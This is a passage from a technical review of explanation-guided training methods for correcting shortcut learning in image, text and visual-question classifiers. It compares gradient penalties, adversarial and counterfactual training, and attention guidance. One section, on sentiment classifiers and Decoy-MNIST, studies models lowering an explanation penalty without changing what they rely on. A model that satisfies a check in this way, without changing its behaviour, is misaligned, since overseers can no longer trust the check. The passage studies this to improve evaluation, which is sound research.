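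The theorem calls an input covered if the model's loss there is below a small threshold φ. The quantity C, which they name coverage, is the greatest distance along the shortcut's axis between any possible input and the nearest covered one. Despite the name, a smaller C is better. The theorem says that

|f(x₁, x₂ + δ) − f(x₁, x₂)| ≤ 2C · (α/β) · δ_max · f_max

As in Theorem 1, α/β is small for smooth functions. δ_max is the greatest distance along the shortcut's axis from any input to a training point, and f_max is the function's largest value.

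Suppose the shortcut can take any value from 0 to 1, but the training data contain only 0. If the model is reliable only at 0, C is 1. If training on altered inputs makes it reliable from 0 to 0.8, C falls to 0.2, which reduces the limit on the change in output to a fifth of its former size. The model can stay just as flexible in its response to the legitimate feature.

The limit as stated is slightly wrong. If C is zero, it implies the shortcut has no effect, but two covered inputs can still have slightly different outputs. With squared error and a threshold of 0.01, each output can be off by 0.1, so the two outputs can differ by 0.2. A larger practical problem is that nobody knows C for a deep network. PGD-Ex can leave undetected gaps, and the guarantee from IBP-Ex applies only to training examples and changes of up to κ.

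### Many masked features

Noise is a weak tool when many masked features carry the same information. Proposition 1 of Heo and colleagues shows this in a linear model. Each of D masked features equals the label y exactly, while one legitimate feature equals y plus noise of variance 1/K. Avg-Ex adds noise of variance 1 to every masked feature. The fitted weight on the legitimate feature is then

K / (K + D)

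and each masked feature gets 1/(K + D). With K = 10, the legitimate feature has a weight of 0.91 if there is one masked feature, 0.5 if there are 10, 0.09 if there are 100 and 0.01 if there are 1,000.

This happens because independent noise averages out. Averaging 100 noisy copies of the label leaves noise with a variance of only 0.01, so the average predicts the label better than the legitimate feature does. In an image, noise on every pixel of a grey panel barely changes the panel's average brightness, so the network can still read the label from it. Stronger noise would help. If its variance is σ², the weight becomes K/(K + D/σ²), so a variance of 100 would restore the weight to 0.91 for 100 masked features.

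The proposition covers only Avg-Ex, though Heo and colleagues take it as a warning about this whole family of methods. A worst-case change can push all D copies in the same direction, in which case their effects don't average out. If the masked features have positive weights that add up to S, the prediction moves by κS however many features there are. For PGD-Ex in a deep network, the difficulty is that the search has more directions to explore.

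The proposition gives no reason to prefer gradient penalties either. In a linear model with squared error, adding noise of variance σ² to the masked features raises the expected loss by σ² Σ w_d², where the sum runs over those features. This equals the squared gradient penalty with λ = σ². Spreading the shortcut's weight over many pixels therefore lowers both penalties equally.

### Results on images

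Heo and colleagues compared these methods on their version of Decoy-MNIST, on plant leaves and on skin lesions. In the plant data, networks learn to tell healthy from diseased leaves partly by the nutrient solution in the background. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Training | Decoy-MNIST | Plant | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
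| CDEP | 10.0% | 54.2% | 60.9% |
| Avg-Ex | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| PGD-Ex | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| IBP-Ex | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| PGD-Ex and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
| IBP-Ex and gradient penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

PGD-Ex's advantage over the gradient penalty is clearest on the plant data, where their scores differed by 10 points and varied little between runs. However, the plant test suits PGD-Ex because it also perturbs the masked region. The researchers had no photographs from outside the laboratory, so they replaced each background with a constant average colour. On skin lesions, the gradient penalty's score had a standard deviation of 7.4 points, which is larger than the difference between the two methods.

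They also tested the methods on six classes of ImageNet photographs with masks marking irrelevant regions. Relative core sensitivity, which is higher when noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background, rose from 47.9 to 52.5 with the gradient penalty and to 58.7 with PGD-Ex. The gradient penalty reduced ordinary accuracy from 96.4% to 88.3%, while PGD-Ex reduced it only to 93.8%. Using both gave a sensitivity of 65.0 and an accuracy of 94.6%.

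Combining the losses had by far its largest effect on Decoy-MNIST, and measurements of the input gradient suggest why. The gradient penalty alone flattened the network's response to the digit as well as to the decoy. IBP-Ex alone kept the network responsive to the digit but did not fully remove the decoy's influence. Its median masked gradient was large, at 6.7, though only about a twentieth of the gradient on the digit. Heo and colleagues report that with both losses, the masked gradient was small both in absolute terms and relative to the gradient on the digit.

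Another possible explanation is that the second term in their objective compares the prediction with the label, not with the original prediction. Suppose the correct class leads its only rival by 10 in logits, and the worst decoy can reduce that lead by 6. The remaining lead of 4 gives a loss of 0.02, so training does little to weaken the decoy's effect further. On a badly written digit with a lead of 5, the same decoy would change the answer. The gradient penalty still penalises the network's dependence on the decoy, even when the decoy cannot change the answer.

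Two details of the set-up make the 95.8% a weaker guide to performance in practice. First, the Decoy-MNIST validation images already had mismatched decoys, so the researchers could choose settings that worked when the shortcut failed. People who don't know how their data will change can't do that. Second, the combination needs a reasonable weight on each part. When the gradient penalty's weight fell from 1 to 0.0001, worst-group accuracy dropped to 57.2%.

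Ghitu and colleagues later repeated part of the comparison with their own set-ups, including a set of small skin images with added decoys. Their worst-group accuracies are much closer together:

| Training | Decoy-MNIST | Decoy skin images | ISIC | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 85.4% | 68.3% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| IBP-Ex | 83.7% | 67.5% | 69.6% | 72.4% |
| Both | 88.1% | 70.1% | 70.9% | 76.0% |

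On the two artificial datasets, IBP-Ex was no better than the gradient penalty. It did better on ISIC and the plant data, but with standard deviations of about 12 and 21 points. Combining the losses added less than 3 points on Decoy-MNIST, compared with nearly 50 in the earlier study. The decoy here is a small corner patch rather than half the image, which fits the idea that the combination helps most when the masked region is large.

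Certified R4, a gradient-based loss, had a higher average than all three on every dataset in this table, though only slightly on ISIC. Like IBP-Ex, it controls the model over a region, not just at the training points. The size of the region a loss controls may matter more than whether the loss uses gradients or outputs. *Explainability-Guided Defense* (2026) similarly combines a gradient penalty on spurious features with adversarial training, but its adversarial changes affect every feature.

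### A different result for visual questions

Ying and colleagues' experiments seem to contradict those of Heo's team. Ying and colleagues tried two ways of making a model ignore unimportant boxes on CLEVR-XAI, a collection of questions about computer-generated scenes. An attribution penalty pushed the scores of those boxes towards zero. Data augmentation trained the model to give the same output for two partly blanked images, one showing only the important boxes and one also showing some unimportant boxes. On out-of-distribution questions, accuracy was 36.8% for the uncorrected model, 38.9% with the attribution penalty and 35.9% with augmentation.

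This is evidence for penalising attributions, but not for gradients. The attribution in that comparison was keep-one-in, which is perturbation-based.

Ying and colleagues conclude that plain input gradients surpassed all the perturbation-based methods. Their evidence comes from the full objective, which combines the attribution penalty with several other terms. With it, plain gradients gave 72.6% accuracy on development data, expected gradients 72.4% and keep-one-in 71.9%, but they report no full-objective score for any other perturbation-based method. When they used only the term that rewards agreement with human annotations, the best score for plain gradients was 71.0%, slightly behind the four perturbation-based methods at 71.1% to 71.2% and expected gradients at 71.8%. None of these gaps is large enough to settle which kind of explainer trains better.

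The disagreement about augmentation may come partly from differences between the tests. In Heo's experiments, the test images change the masked features, so a model that ignores those features should do well. The out-of-distribution questions instead change how often each type of question occurs, which alters the link between wording and answers. A model that ignores every irrelevant box could still do poorly on these questions if it relies on the wording.

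The augmentation was also mild. It drew one random set of boxes per example instead of searching for the worst set, so it is closer to Avg-Ex than to PGD-Ex. Avg-Ex was the weakest of the three versions in Heo's experiments too.

The number of features probably matters more for the attributions than for augmentation, since attributions are much easier to compute for 15 boxes than for a whole image. But extra computation did not help much. SHAP's accuracy was 71.05% with two additional passes per example and 71.18% with 15 or 30, while expected gradients did slightly worse with more passes.

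The choice of replacement value had a much larger effect. With a leave-one-out attribution, replacing a box with zeros, negative ones, a noisy version of itself or a box from another example gave between 67.5% and 68.8% accuracy on the development data. Shuffling the numbers across boxes gave 43.1%. A plain gradient penalty requires no such choice, which may be its main practical advantage here.

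### Are the altered inputs too unnatural?

Perturbation-based losses have the same weakness as occlusion maps, since the output may change only because the altered input is unfamiliar. A loss that penalises this change may teach the model to tolerate grey boxes without teaching it to ignore the shortcut.

The usual reply is to train on altered inputs so that they become familiar. Ying and colleagues follow this advice, from earlier work by Peter Hase and others, by training models on images with random boxes replaced. An uncorrected model answered 71.4% of ordinary test questions correctly but only 48.8% when it saw just the important boxes. After training with random replacements, the figures were 71.7% and 73.6%. Most of the original drop therefore probably came from unfamiliar inputs rather than missing information, although the training may also have changed which boxes the model uses.

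Losses such as PGD-Ex already include this remedy, because they train the model on the inputs they alter. But training on one kind of alteration does not guarantee that the model will respond correctly to another. For example, a model that ignores noise on a patch may still change its prediction when the patch is removed.

Heo and colleagues tested this by painting over the patches in benign skin images with an average colour. The PGD-Ex network recognised 99.0% of these images as benign with the patch but only 62.2% without it. The IBP-Ex network fell from 98.5% to 81.6%. They suggest that IBP-Ex did better because it covers every combination of pixel values within the permitted range, while PGD-Ex trains only on the changes its search finds. The scores without patches had standard deviations of about 17 points, so the ranking is uncertain, but both networks evidently still used the patch.

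In the skin data, training on altered patches can also create a new shortcut. Only benign images contain patches, so any noise that covers the patches also appears only in benign images. The loss does not penalize using this shortcut, since "benign" is the right answer each time. Adding the same altered patches to malignant images would break the link between the noise and the benign label. It would also train the network on malignant lesions with patches, the combination that is most dangerous in practice.

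### Generated counterfactual images

Image generators can make more natural alterations. A counterfactual image is a photograph with the smallest realistic change that makes the classifier switch its answer. Searching for one resembles PGD-Ex, but no mask limits the search, and a generative model keeps the result close to real images. Without the generative model, the search tends to produce an adversarial example, whose barely visible noise changes the answer without revealing what the classifier relies on.

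Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) turns these images into training data. It starts with a classifier that may use a shortcut and generates counterfactuals of the training images with a diffusion model, which creates images by removing noise. A teacher, ideally a human expert, then judges whether each image belongs to the new class. If only the shortcut has changed, the image keeps its old label and joins the training set. For example, a benign lesion that the classifier calls malignant only because the patch was removed would become a new benign example. Retraining on the enlarged set weakens the link between shortcut and label, and the cycle can repeat.

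Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared CFKD with four other corrections on artificial and real images. The other corrections included a penalty on the gradient along a direction that represents the shortcut inside the network, and two methods that rebalance training between groups of examples. They made the task hard by using little data, strong shortcuts, and validation sets that contained the same shortcuts. CFKD improved generalisation most consistently.

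The result supports training on realistic alterations, but it does not directly test gradient-based against perturbation-based losses, because the comparison omits the 2017 penalty and the methods from Heo's team. Bender also helped develop CFKD. It benefits from a teacher who can label any generated image correctly. An unbiased model can take that role in large experiments, but in a hospital a dermatologist would have to judge the images.

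*Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) brings an explainer back into this kind of training by using an attribution method to find compact regions that change a model's decision. It then alters those regions and trains the model on the resulting images. An inaccurate attribution could make it alter the wrong regions, but the loss depends on the model's answers, so changing the attribution alone cannot lower it.

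CFKD's main advantage over methods that rebalance groups is that it can create examples the data lack. Earlier experiments by Bender and others found that it reduced reliance on a shortcut even when the shortcut and the label always occurred together. However, CFKD needs many generated images, and the number grows quickly with the number of classes because each counterfactual covers only one change of class.

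## Can a model satisfy the loss without changing what it relies on?

A model can lower the explanation penalty without relying less on the features the penalty was meant to suppress. Gaming the explanation loss in this way can happen even when no one sets out to fool an explainer, because gradient descent doesn't favor a real correction if changing the explanation alone lowers the loss as much.

The explainer used in training can't reveal the problem because training has optimised its output directly. A better check is a held-out explainer, one that played no part in training the model. If the model has stopped using a feature, other explainers should also give that feature less importance.

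### Guiding attention in a sentiment classifier

In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) built their experiments around this check. They trained a transformer language model, BigBird-RoBERTa, to classify about 6,900 snippets of film reviews as positive or negative. Each snippet had a rationale, a mask marking the words that justify its label. The explanation loss was the average absolute difference between the attribution and the rationale.

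The training used three explainers. Top-layer attention is the weight the last layer gives each word's position when it updates the vector used for classification. Attention rollout combines attention weights from every layer. The third multiplies each input value by its gradient.

Two slower explainers, ALTI and DecompX, were used only for evaluation. Both trace each word's contribution through all the layers and account for the size of the vectors that attention combines. DecompX also covers the other components of each layer, and one version includes the final classifier.

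Agreement with the rationales is an AUC score, roughly the chance that a word inside the rationale scores higher than a word outside it, so random scores would give 50. Without guidance, top-layer attention scored 35.6, so the last layer tended to give more attention to words outside the rationale. Guiding it raised the score to 78.6, averaged over 15 training runs. The score for DecompX with the classifier went from 58.5 to 58.4, and rollout stayed at 27.9. ALTI rose a little, from 59.0 to 64.5.

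Ferreira and colleagues also compared the attributions directly and found that, for explainers outside the loss, those of guided and unguided models were about as similar as those of two unguided models with different random seeds. Yet the guided classifier did slightly better on unfamiliar text, with an average F1 score of 93.1 on a separate set of full-length film reviews, against 91.0 without guidance. Someone who looked only at the attention maps and the accuracy would have concluded that the method had worked as intended.

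### Why the last layer is easy to satisfy

Each layer of a transformer mixes information between positions, so by the last layer, the vector at the position of "greatest" no longer describes only that word. If a lower layer has copied information about "sequel" into that position, the last layer can use that information while attending only to "greatest" and giving "sequel" an attention score of zero.

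Ferreira and colleagues infer that something like this happened, and that the unwanted computation took place in layers the explainer does not read. They scored the attributions layer by layer and found that guiding top-layer attention improved agreement with the rationales only at the top. This result also fits a simpler account in which no computation had to move to other layers. The lower layers may already have mixed information from different words, so that training changed only the final set of weights.

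A loss on rollout is harder to satisfy this way. Rollout averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, which represents the connection that carries each position's vector forward unchanged, then multiplies the resulting matrices together. If the lower layer's attention at "greatest" points entirely to "sequel", rollout passes half of the score at "greatest" to "sequel", where the loss can penalise it.

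The derivatives differ in the same way. The derivative of rollout at one layer contains the derivative of rollout at the layer below, and so on down to the input. The derivative of a loss on top-layer attention has no such term. The loss can still alter the lower layers, because their vectors determine the top layer's attention, but it does not penalise the mixing itself.

Image networks can have a similar gap. *Spatial Attention Supervision for Defect Localization* (Rezvani Boroujeni, Saraf and colleagues, 2026) trained classifiers to find faulty glass bottles, with a loss that pushed the last convolutional layer's average activation map towards the defect. On held-out images, this map located defects significantly better in four of eight comparisons, with no significant change in classification. But the map leaves out the weight the classifier gives each channel. If 99 channels respond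 to the defect and have a weight of zero, while one responds to the background and has a weight of 10, the map highlights the defect even though the score comes entirely from the background.

### Forcing the explanation loss down

Adding a loss on rollout had little effect at first. Rollout's agreement with the rationales rose only from 27.9 to 28.7, and the explanation loss stopped at 0.064, although training on that loss alone brought it down to 0.032. Ferreira and colleagues had chosen λ for classification performance, which favoured settings that left the explanation loss high.

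They therefore turned the explanation loss into a constraint:

minimise L_task subject to L_exp ≤ b

The bound b is close to the lowest explanation loss that training on it alone can reach. The optimiser adjusts the weight on the explanation loss during training to meet this bound. The table shows agreement with the rationales, followed by F1 on the original test set and on the full-length film reviews:

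| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input × gradient | ALTI | DecompX with classifier | F1, original | F1, full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 |
| Attention, ordinary loss | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 94.3 | 93.1 |
| Attention, constrained | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 57.6 | 94.5 | 90.6 |
| Rollout, ordinary loss | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 58.6 | 94.1 | 92.7 |
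| Rollout, constrained | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 91.1 | 89.6 |
| Input × gradient, constrained | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 61.3 | 91.6 | 75.8 |

Constraining top-layer attention raised its own score further but did not change DecompX's score, so a weak penalty did not cause the earlier failure. Constraining rollout changed every explainer's score. It also lowered F1 by about 3 points on the original test set and by 1.5 to 2.5 points on four other collections of reviews.

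That loss of accuracy is a sign that the model had changed what it used. It also suggests that words outside the rationales carry useful information, unlike a decoy, which a model can ignore without losing accuracy. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) found that this varies between models. Across six datasets, showing only the rationale generally lowered the confidence of BERT but raised that of ModernBERT, a newer version. When they trained models to attend to rationales, the effect on accuracy was inconsistent across tasks and models.

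Covering every layer is not enough either. Input × gradient covers every layer, but constraining it changed DecompX with the classifier by less than 3 points and made results on the full-length reviews erratic, with a standard deviation of 15 points. This is possibly because a gradient describes the network's behavior only for inputs very close to the given text.

Rollout ignores the size of the vectors that attention multiplies. An attention weight of 0.01 on a vector of length 100 contributes as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1. Training could therefore lower a rollout penalty by shrinking the attention to unwanted words and enlarging their vectors. ALTI and DecompX account for vector size, and their large gains suggest that training did not mainly lower the penalty this way.

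### The wrong-reason score on Decoy-MNIST

On images, Friedrich and colleagues measured how much of a known shortcut an explainer highlights. Their wrong-reason score sets negative attributions to zero, rescales the rest to lie between 0 and 1, and applies a threshold α, which can be the average pixel score over all the test maps:

wrong-reason score = (masked pixels scoring above α) / (all masked pixels)

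On Decoy-MNIST, the mask covers the grey square, so a score of 100% means that the explainer highlights the whole square. They compared a penalty on input gradients, a penalty on Grad-CAM, and counterexample training, which uses no explanation loss but adds copies of the images with the squares randomised:

| Training | Test accuracy | Input gradient | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 78.9% | 23.1% | 38.7% | 59.8% |
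| Input-gradient penalty | 98.8% | 0.0% | 13.3% | 32.1% |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4% | 11.9% | 1.5% | 33.3% |
| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 7.3% | 14.7% | 36.9% |

Each penalty reduced the score of the explainer used in training to nearly zero. The other explainers' scores also fell, but stayed well above zero. Friedrich and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the internal explainer, and conclude that the methods work reliably only on that explainer.

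### Remaining reliance or unreliable explainers?

If Grad-CAM and LIME are right, the corrected network still uses the squares, but its test accuracy limits how important they can be. The test images contain squares in random shades, which often misled the uncorrected network. The network trained with the input-gradient penalty reached 98.8% accuracy on them, the same as a network trained without decoys. However, accuracy only measures whether the network's answers are right, so the squares could still alter its confidence, and they might change its answers on digits harder to read than those in MNIST.

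The other reading is that the held-out explainers highlight squares that the network no longer uses. This is plausible because the score counts pixels above a threshold, however far above it they are. With a threshold of 0.1, a square whose pixels fall from 1.0 to 0.2 still scores 100%.

Grad-CAM is also too coarse for such a small target. The follow-up paper discussed below describes a network with two 5-by-5 convolutions, each followed by pooling. With the usual 2-by-2 pooling, each unit in the second convolutional layer responds to a 14-by-14-pixel area, a quarter of the image. A unit at the corner can therefore respond to the digit, and Grad-CAM would then highlight the 4-by-4 square as well as the digit.

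The results for counterexamples support this second reading. That method has no explanation loss to game, yet its wrong-reason scores under Grad-CAM and LIME are slightly higher than the gradient penalty's. Some of the remaining score may therefore be a minimum that these explainers would give almost any network. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the original images stay in the training set and their squares still help predict the label. The wrong-reason score of a network trained without decoys would be a better baseline, but Friedrich and colleagues do not report it.

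Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) show in *Feature salience* how high such a floor can be. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs under three conditions: a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images, on half of each, or on none. They then applied five explainers, including integrated gradients and two versions of LRP, to the same test photographs with and without the watermark.

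When the watermark was present, the watermarked area received about twice the average importance per pixel, whether the network had been trained on data where the watermark predicted the label or on data where it appeared equally often in both classes. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance, while the training data explained only 2% to 3%. The networks' performance differed much more. On images where the watermark was uninformative, the area under the ROC curve was 0.79 for networks that had learned the shortcut and 0.89 for those trained on balanced data.

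Some of that importance may be accurate, because a network can respond to a watermark that does not predict the label, for example by correcting for how it brightens the animal underneath. However, when the same pictures were stored with dark pixels as high numbers, gradient SHAP and LRP-ε gave watermarked areas less importance rather than more, even though the content had not changed and the networks classified the pictures about as well. Clark and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM or LIME, so their results do not directly explain the scores on Decoy-MNIST.

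Unreliable explainers are a less convincing explanation for the sentiment results. DecompX's score did not change when Ferreira and colleagues guided top-layer attention, but it changed by 18 points when they constrained rollout, so DecompX could detect a change in the same kind of model. On the unguided classifier, ALTI and both versions of DecompX were also the best of the explainers at identifying words whose removal or retention affected the prediction. Ferreira and colleagues report that test only for the unguided classifier, and they studied one pretrained model on one task. Their evidence for gaming is strong but indirect, because it comes from explainers and not from changing the words outside the rationale.

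Gaming the loss was also more rewarding and easier in the sentiment experiment than in the digit experiment. The sentiment classifier would have lost useful information by actually changing what it relied on, and its loss depended only on the last layer. The digit network could ignore the grey square without losing any information about the digit, and its loss used the input gradient, which passes through every layer.

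### Related explainers are weak checks

A held-out explainer that resembles the training explainer provides little independent evidence. Dembinsky and colleagues penalised input gradients, then evaluated their networks with six explainers. Agreement with the masks improved similarly for input gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. It improved less, and less consistently, for occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which work by altering the input.

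*One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting, 2023) reports the same result on Decoy-MNIST (XIL is explanatory interactive learning). The input-gradient penalty cut the wrong-reason score of integrated gradients from 41.3% to zero, although integrated gradients was not part of the loss. A check with integrated gradients alone would have found no trace of the square, but LIME still highlighted about a third of it.

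They propose training on several explainers at once, using a weighted sum of the losses. Penalising input gradients and Grad-CAM together reduced Grad-CAM's wrong-reason score from 13.3% to 3.1% and LIME's from 32.1% to 29.6%. Adding a third penalty, based on influence functions, lowered LIME's score to 27.9%. Accuracy on Decoy-MNIST stayed at about 98%, but on the Fashion-MNIST version it fell from 89.4% with the input-gradient penalty alone to 86.9% when the Grad-CAM penalty was added.

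Adding an explainer to the loss leaves fewer solutions that change only the explanation. But once training has optimised Grad-CAM's score, a low score is no longer independent evidence. LIME's score, which was held out of training, hardly changed. This could mean that the score has a floor or that the model still uses the square in a way that all the penalties miss. Combining explainers is most useful when they miss different things. Input gradients and SmoothGrad with very little noise, for instance, would both miss a response that lies between the training points.

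### Testing the behaviour itself

An experimenter can test whether a model relies on a shortcut without choosing an explainer, by changing the shortcut and observing the model's answer. On Decoy-MNIST, this could mean keeping each digit fixed, varying only the shade of the square, and recording how much the class probabilities change. The same measurement on a network trained without decoys would supply the missing reference. For the sentiment classifiers, the experimenter could replace words outside the rationale and compare how guided and unguided models respond.

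Dembinsky and colleagues built a test of this kind. They placed Fashion-MNIST clothes on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured patch in a corner, a type of background that matched the label, or a tint over the whole image. After training, they showed each network images with only the object and images with only the shortcut. Their measure is

foreground preference = accuracy on object-only images − accuracy on shortcut-only images

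An uncorrected ResNet18 scored higher on the patch alone than on the object alone, even when the patch had matched the label in only half of the training images. Penalising attribution outside the object, or rewarding attributions that matched its outline, shifted this balance only slightly and inconsistently. Training on extra images that showed the object without its surroundings shifted the balance most reliably for patches and backgrounds that usually matched the label. This training worked less well for the tint, which also covers the object.

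The form of their penalty may partly explain the weak results. Because it rescales each attribution map to a total of one, training can lower the penalty without making the network less sensitive to the patch, as with the Energy loss. Their choice of λ does not explain the results, since they selected the value that gave the best accuracy on images with randomly assigned shortcuts.

Tests of faithfulness are a poor substitute for tests of behaviour. When a patch in the images matched the label 95% of the time, training ResNet18 with a combined objective improved its accuracy, its preference for the foreground and its agreement with the masks. But the attributions became worse at identifying which pixels changed the prediction when replaced. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the explanations had shifted towards the object more than the model's behaviour had.

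Faithfulness may also fall because the correction worked. An uncorrected network's answer depends heavily on one small patch, so its important pixels are easy to rank. After a correction, the evidence is spread across a whole garment, which may make the pixels harder to rank. Consistent with this, training on object-only images, which involves no explanation loss, improved both accuracy and foreground preference in one of the background settings but also lowered the faithfulness of all six explainers.

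In medical imaging too, a map can point to the right place more often without consistently describing the model better. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a network to distinguish three types of brain tumour, with a loss that rewarded Grad-CAM maps for staying consistent when the scan was flipped or cropped. The map's highest point fell inside the tumour in 36.0% of scans, up from 27.2%. On three tests that removed or restored parts of the scan, one score improved, one worsened and one did not change. The loss used no tumour masks, so this is not a case of gaming. The comparison rests on a single random seed.

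Explanations can also change when the behaviour of interest does not. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) added a penalty meant to reduce stereotyping in a classifier of human-rights cases. In all five training runs, the classifier's SHAP explanations became less faithful on one of the standard measures, while its accuracy and the disparities between demographic groups stayed the same. They conclude that fairness has to be measured directly.

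Behavioural tests also need a held-out way of altering the shortcut, one not used in training, because a network can learn to tolerate one alteration and still use the shortcut, as Heo and colleagues showed in a test with painted-over patches.

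## When accuracy improves, are the explanations the cause?

An explanation loss can raise accuracy even when its masks are meaningless. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) showed this for visual question answering in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, where they retested two methods that train a model to rely on the image regions people consider relevant to a question. Both had raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points on VQA-CPv2, a benchmark whose answer frequencies differ between training and testing. For yes/no questions, "no" is the more common answer in training and "yes" in testing, so a model that answers from the wording alone does badly.

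Both methods score a region by summing the gradients of an answer's probability with respect to that region's features. HINT (Human Importance Aware Network Tuning) penalises the model when these scores rank the regions differently from human attention maps. SCR (Self-Critical Reasoning) penalises it when an unimportant region scores higher than an important one, or when the region that most supports the right answer supports a wrong answer more.

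Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned a trained model, called UpDn, with the human annotations and then with false ones. For the irrelevant annotations, they subtracted each human score from 1, which made the least important regions the most important. They also used random scores, either fixed or redrawn on every pass through the data. The table shows accuracies on VQA-CPv2 for HINT and for a penalty that uses no annotations:

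| Fine-tuning | Training | Test | Test: yes/no | Test: number | Test: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 40.1% | 41.1% | 12.0% | 47.2% |
| HINT, human | 73.9% | 48.2% | 65.2% | 13.8% | 47.5% |
| HINT, irrelevant | 71.2% | 48.0% | 67.2% | 13.5% | 47.1% |
| HINT, fixed random | 72.0% | 48.1% | 66.9% | 13.8% | 46.9% |
| HINT, redrawn random | 71.9% | 48.1% | 67.1% | 13.9% | 46.9% |
| Penalty without annotations | 78.0% | 48.9% | 69.8% | 11.3% | 47.8% |

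SCR scored 49.1% or 49.2% with each of the four kinds of annotation. For both methods, the differences between human, irrelevant and random annotations were not statistically significant. HINT models trained on human and on false annotations were also both right or both wrong on about 90% of the test questions.

### Forgetting the answer frequencies

Shrestha and colleagues conclude that these methods work by making the model rely less on which answers were common in training. Almost all of the gain came from yes/no questions, where the common answer changes between training and testing. Suppose 70% of the training answers are "no" and 70% of the test answers are "yes". Without using the image, a model that always answers "no" scores 30% on the test and one that answers at random scores 50%.

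Two other results fit this account. Training accuracy fell by 6 to 14 points across the methods, and on VQAv2, where the answer frequencies stay the same, HINT with human annotations lowered validation accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

The penalty without annotations was a direct test of the idea. It trains the model to give every answer a score of zero, including the correct one:

L( f(x), y ) + λ · L( f(x), 0 )

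Here L is the binary cross-entropy, computed for each possible answer. Applying this penalty to a fixed 1% of the training data was enough to match HINT.

The experiment shows that the annotations were unnecessary, but it is less clear about why accuracy rose. If an answer is correct in a fraction q of similar examples, the ordinary loss is lowest when its score is q, and the penalty moves that minimum to q/(1 + λ). Every score shrinks by the same factor, so a model that reached the minimum would still choose the same answers. The penalty probably works because fine-tuning stops well before the minimum, and early changes weaken the strongest habits most. Yes/no accuracy of 65% to 70% is higher than random guessing would give, so the models may use some visual evidence once the habit weakens, or they may have come to favour "yes".

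HINT improved the explanations slightly, but this made no difference to accuracy. The rank correlation between the model's region scores and the human ones rose from 0.01 to 0.10 with human annotations, and to about 0.05 with random ones. Even after training on human annotations, the model's highest-scoring region was outside the three most relevant ones for 70% of the questions it answered correctly.

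In a round-up of papers on the Alignment Forum, Quintin suggests another reason why random annotations might help, which is that they shrink the model's gradients and make its behaviour smoother. This follows easily for a squared gradient penalty. If each feature has a probability q of being masked and the masks change constantly, the average penalty is

λq · Σ_d g_d²

where g_d is the gradient for feature d. This is a penalty on the whole gradient, like the one Drucker and Le Cun used in 1992. It would also fit Ghitu and colleagues' suspicion that weight decay produced much of the improvement in earlier papers.

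Smoothing explains the VQA-CPv2 results less well. The HINT and SCR losses compare regions' scores with one another, so under random rankings a model can lower the loss by making the scores equal, without making them small. The penalty without annotations doesn't involve input gradients, yet it worked as well as HINT.

### VisFIS and its random-mask control

Ying and colleagues designed VisFIS (Visual Feature Importance Supervision) partly in response to this result. It adds four terms to the ordinary loss. Let e be the human scores for the boxes in an image, x_e the image with only the important boxes left in place, and x_u the image with only the unimportant ones:

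| Term | Formula | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | L( f(x_e), y ) | The right answer from the important boxes alone |
| Uncertainty | KL( uniform, f(x_u) ) | Equal probabilities for all answers when the important boxes are missing |
| Invariance | Σ \|E_j\| over unimportant boxes j | Low attribution for unimportant boxes |
| Alignment | −cos( E, e ) | Attributions in the same proportions as the human scores |

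KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Only invariance and alignment use an explanation E, which here is the input gradient. Sufficiency and uncertainty use the human annotations to alter the input, so they can change the model without any explainer.

Ying and colleagues tested VisFIS on CLEVR-XAI and on two collections of questions about photographs, GQA and VQA-HAT. The accuracies on the out-of-distribution questions were:

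| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| Random boxes removed | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| HINT | 38.0% | 32.0% | 27.4% |
| SCR | 37.3% | 31.6% | 28.3% |
| VisFIS, human masks | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS, random masks | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

In the VQA-HAT results, which leave out yes/no and number questions, neither HINT nor SCR improves on the uncorrected model. This supports the view that their earlier gains came from yes/no answers. VisFIS improves on the uncorrected model, but only with human masks, so the content of the masks matters for this method.

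The random masks lowered accuracy below that of the uncorrected model, so they are not a neutral comparison. If a question is about the colour of a ball and a random mask marks the ball as unimportant, the uncertainty term trains the model to give an uncertain answer when the ball is visible. The 10.5-point gap between human and random masks on CLEVR-XAI therefore includes both the benefit of good masks and the harm of bad ones. VisFIS gained 4.7 points over a model trained on images with random boxes removed, which needs no annotations.

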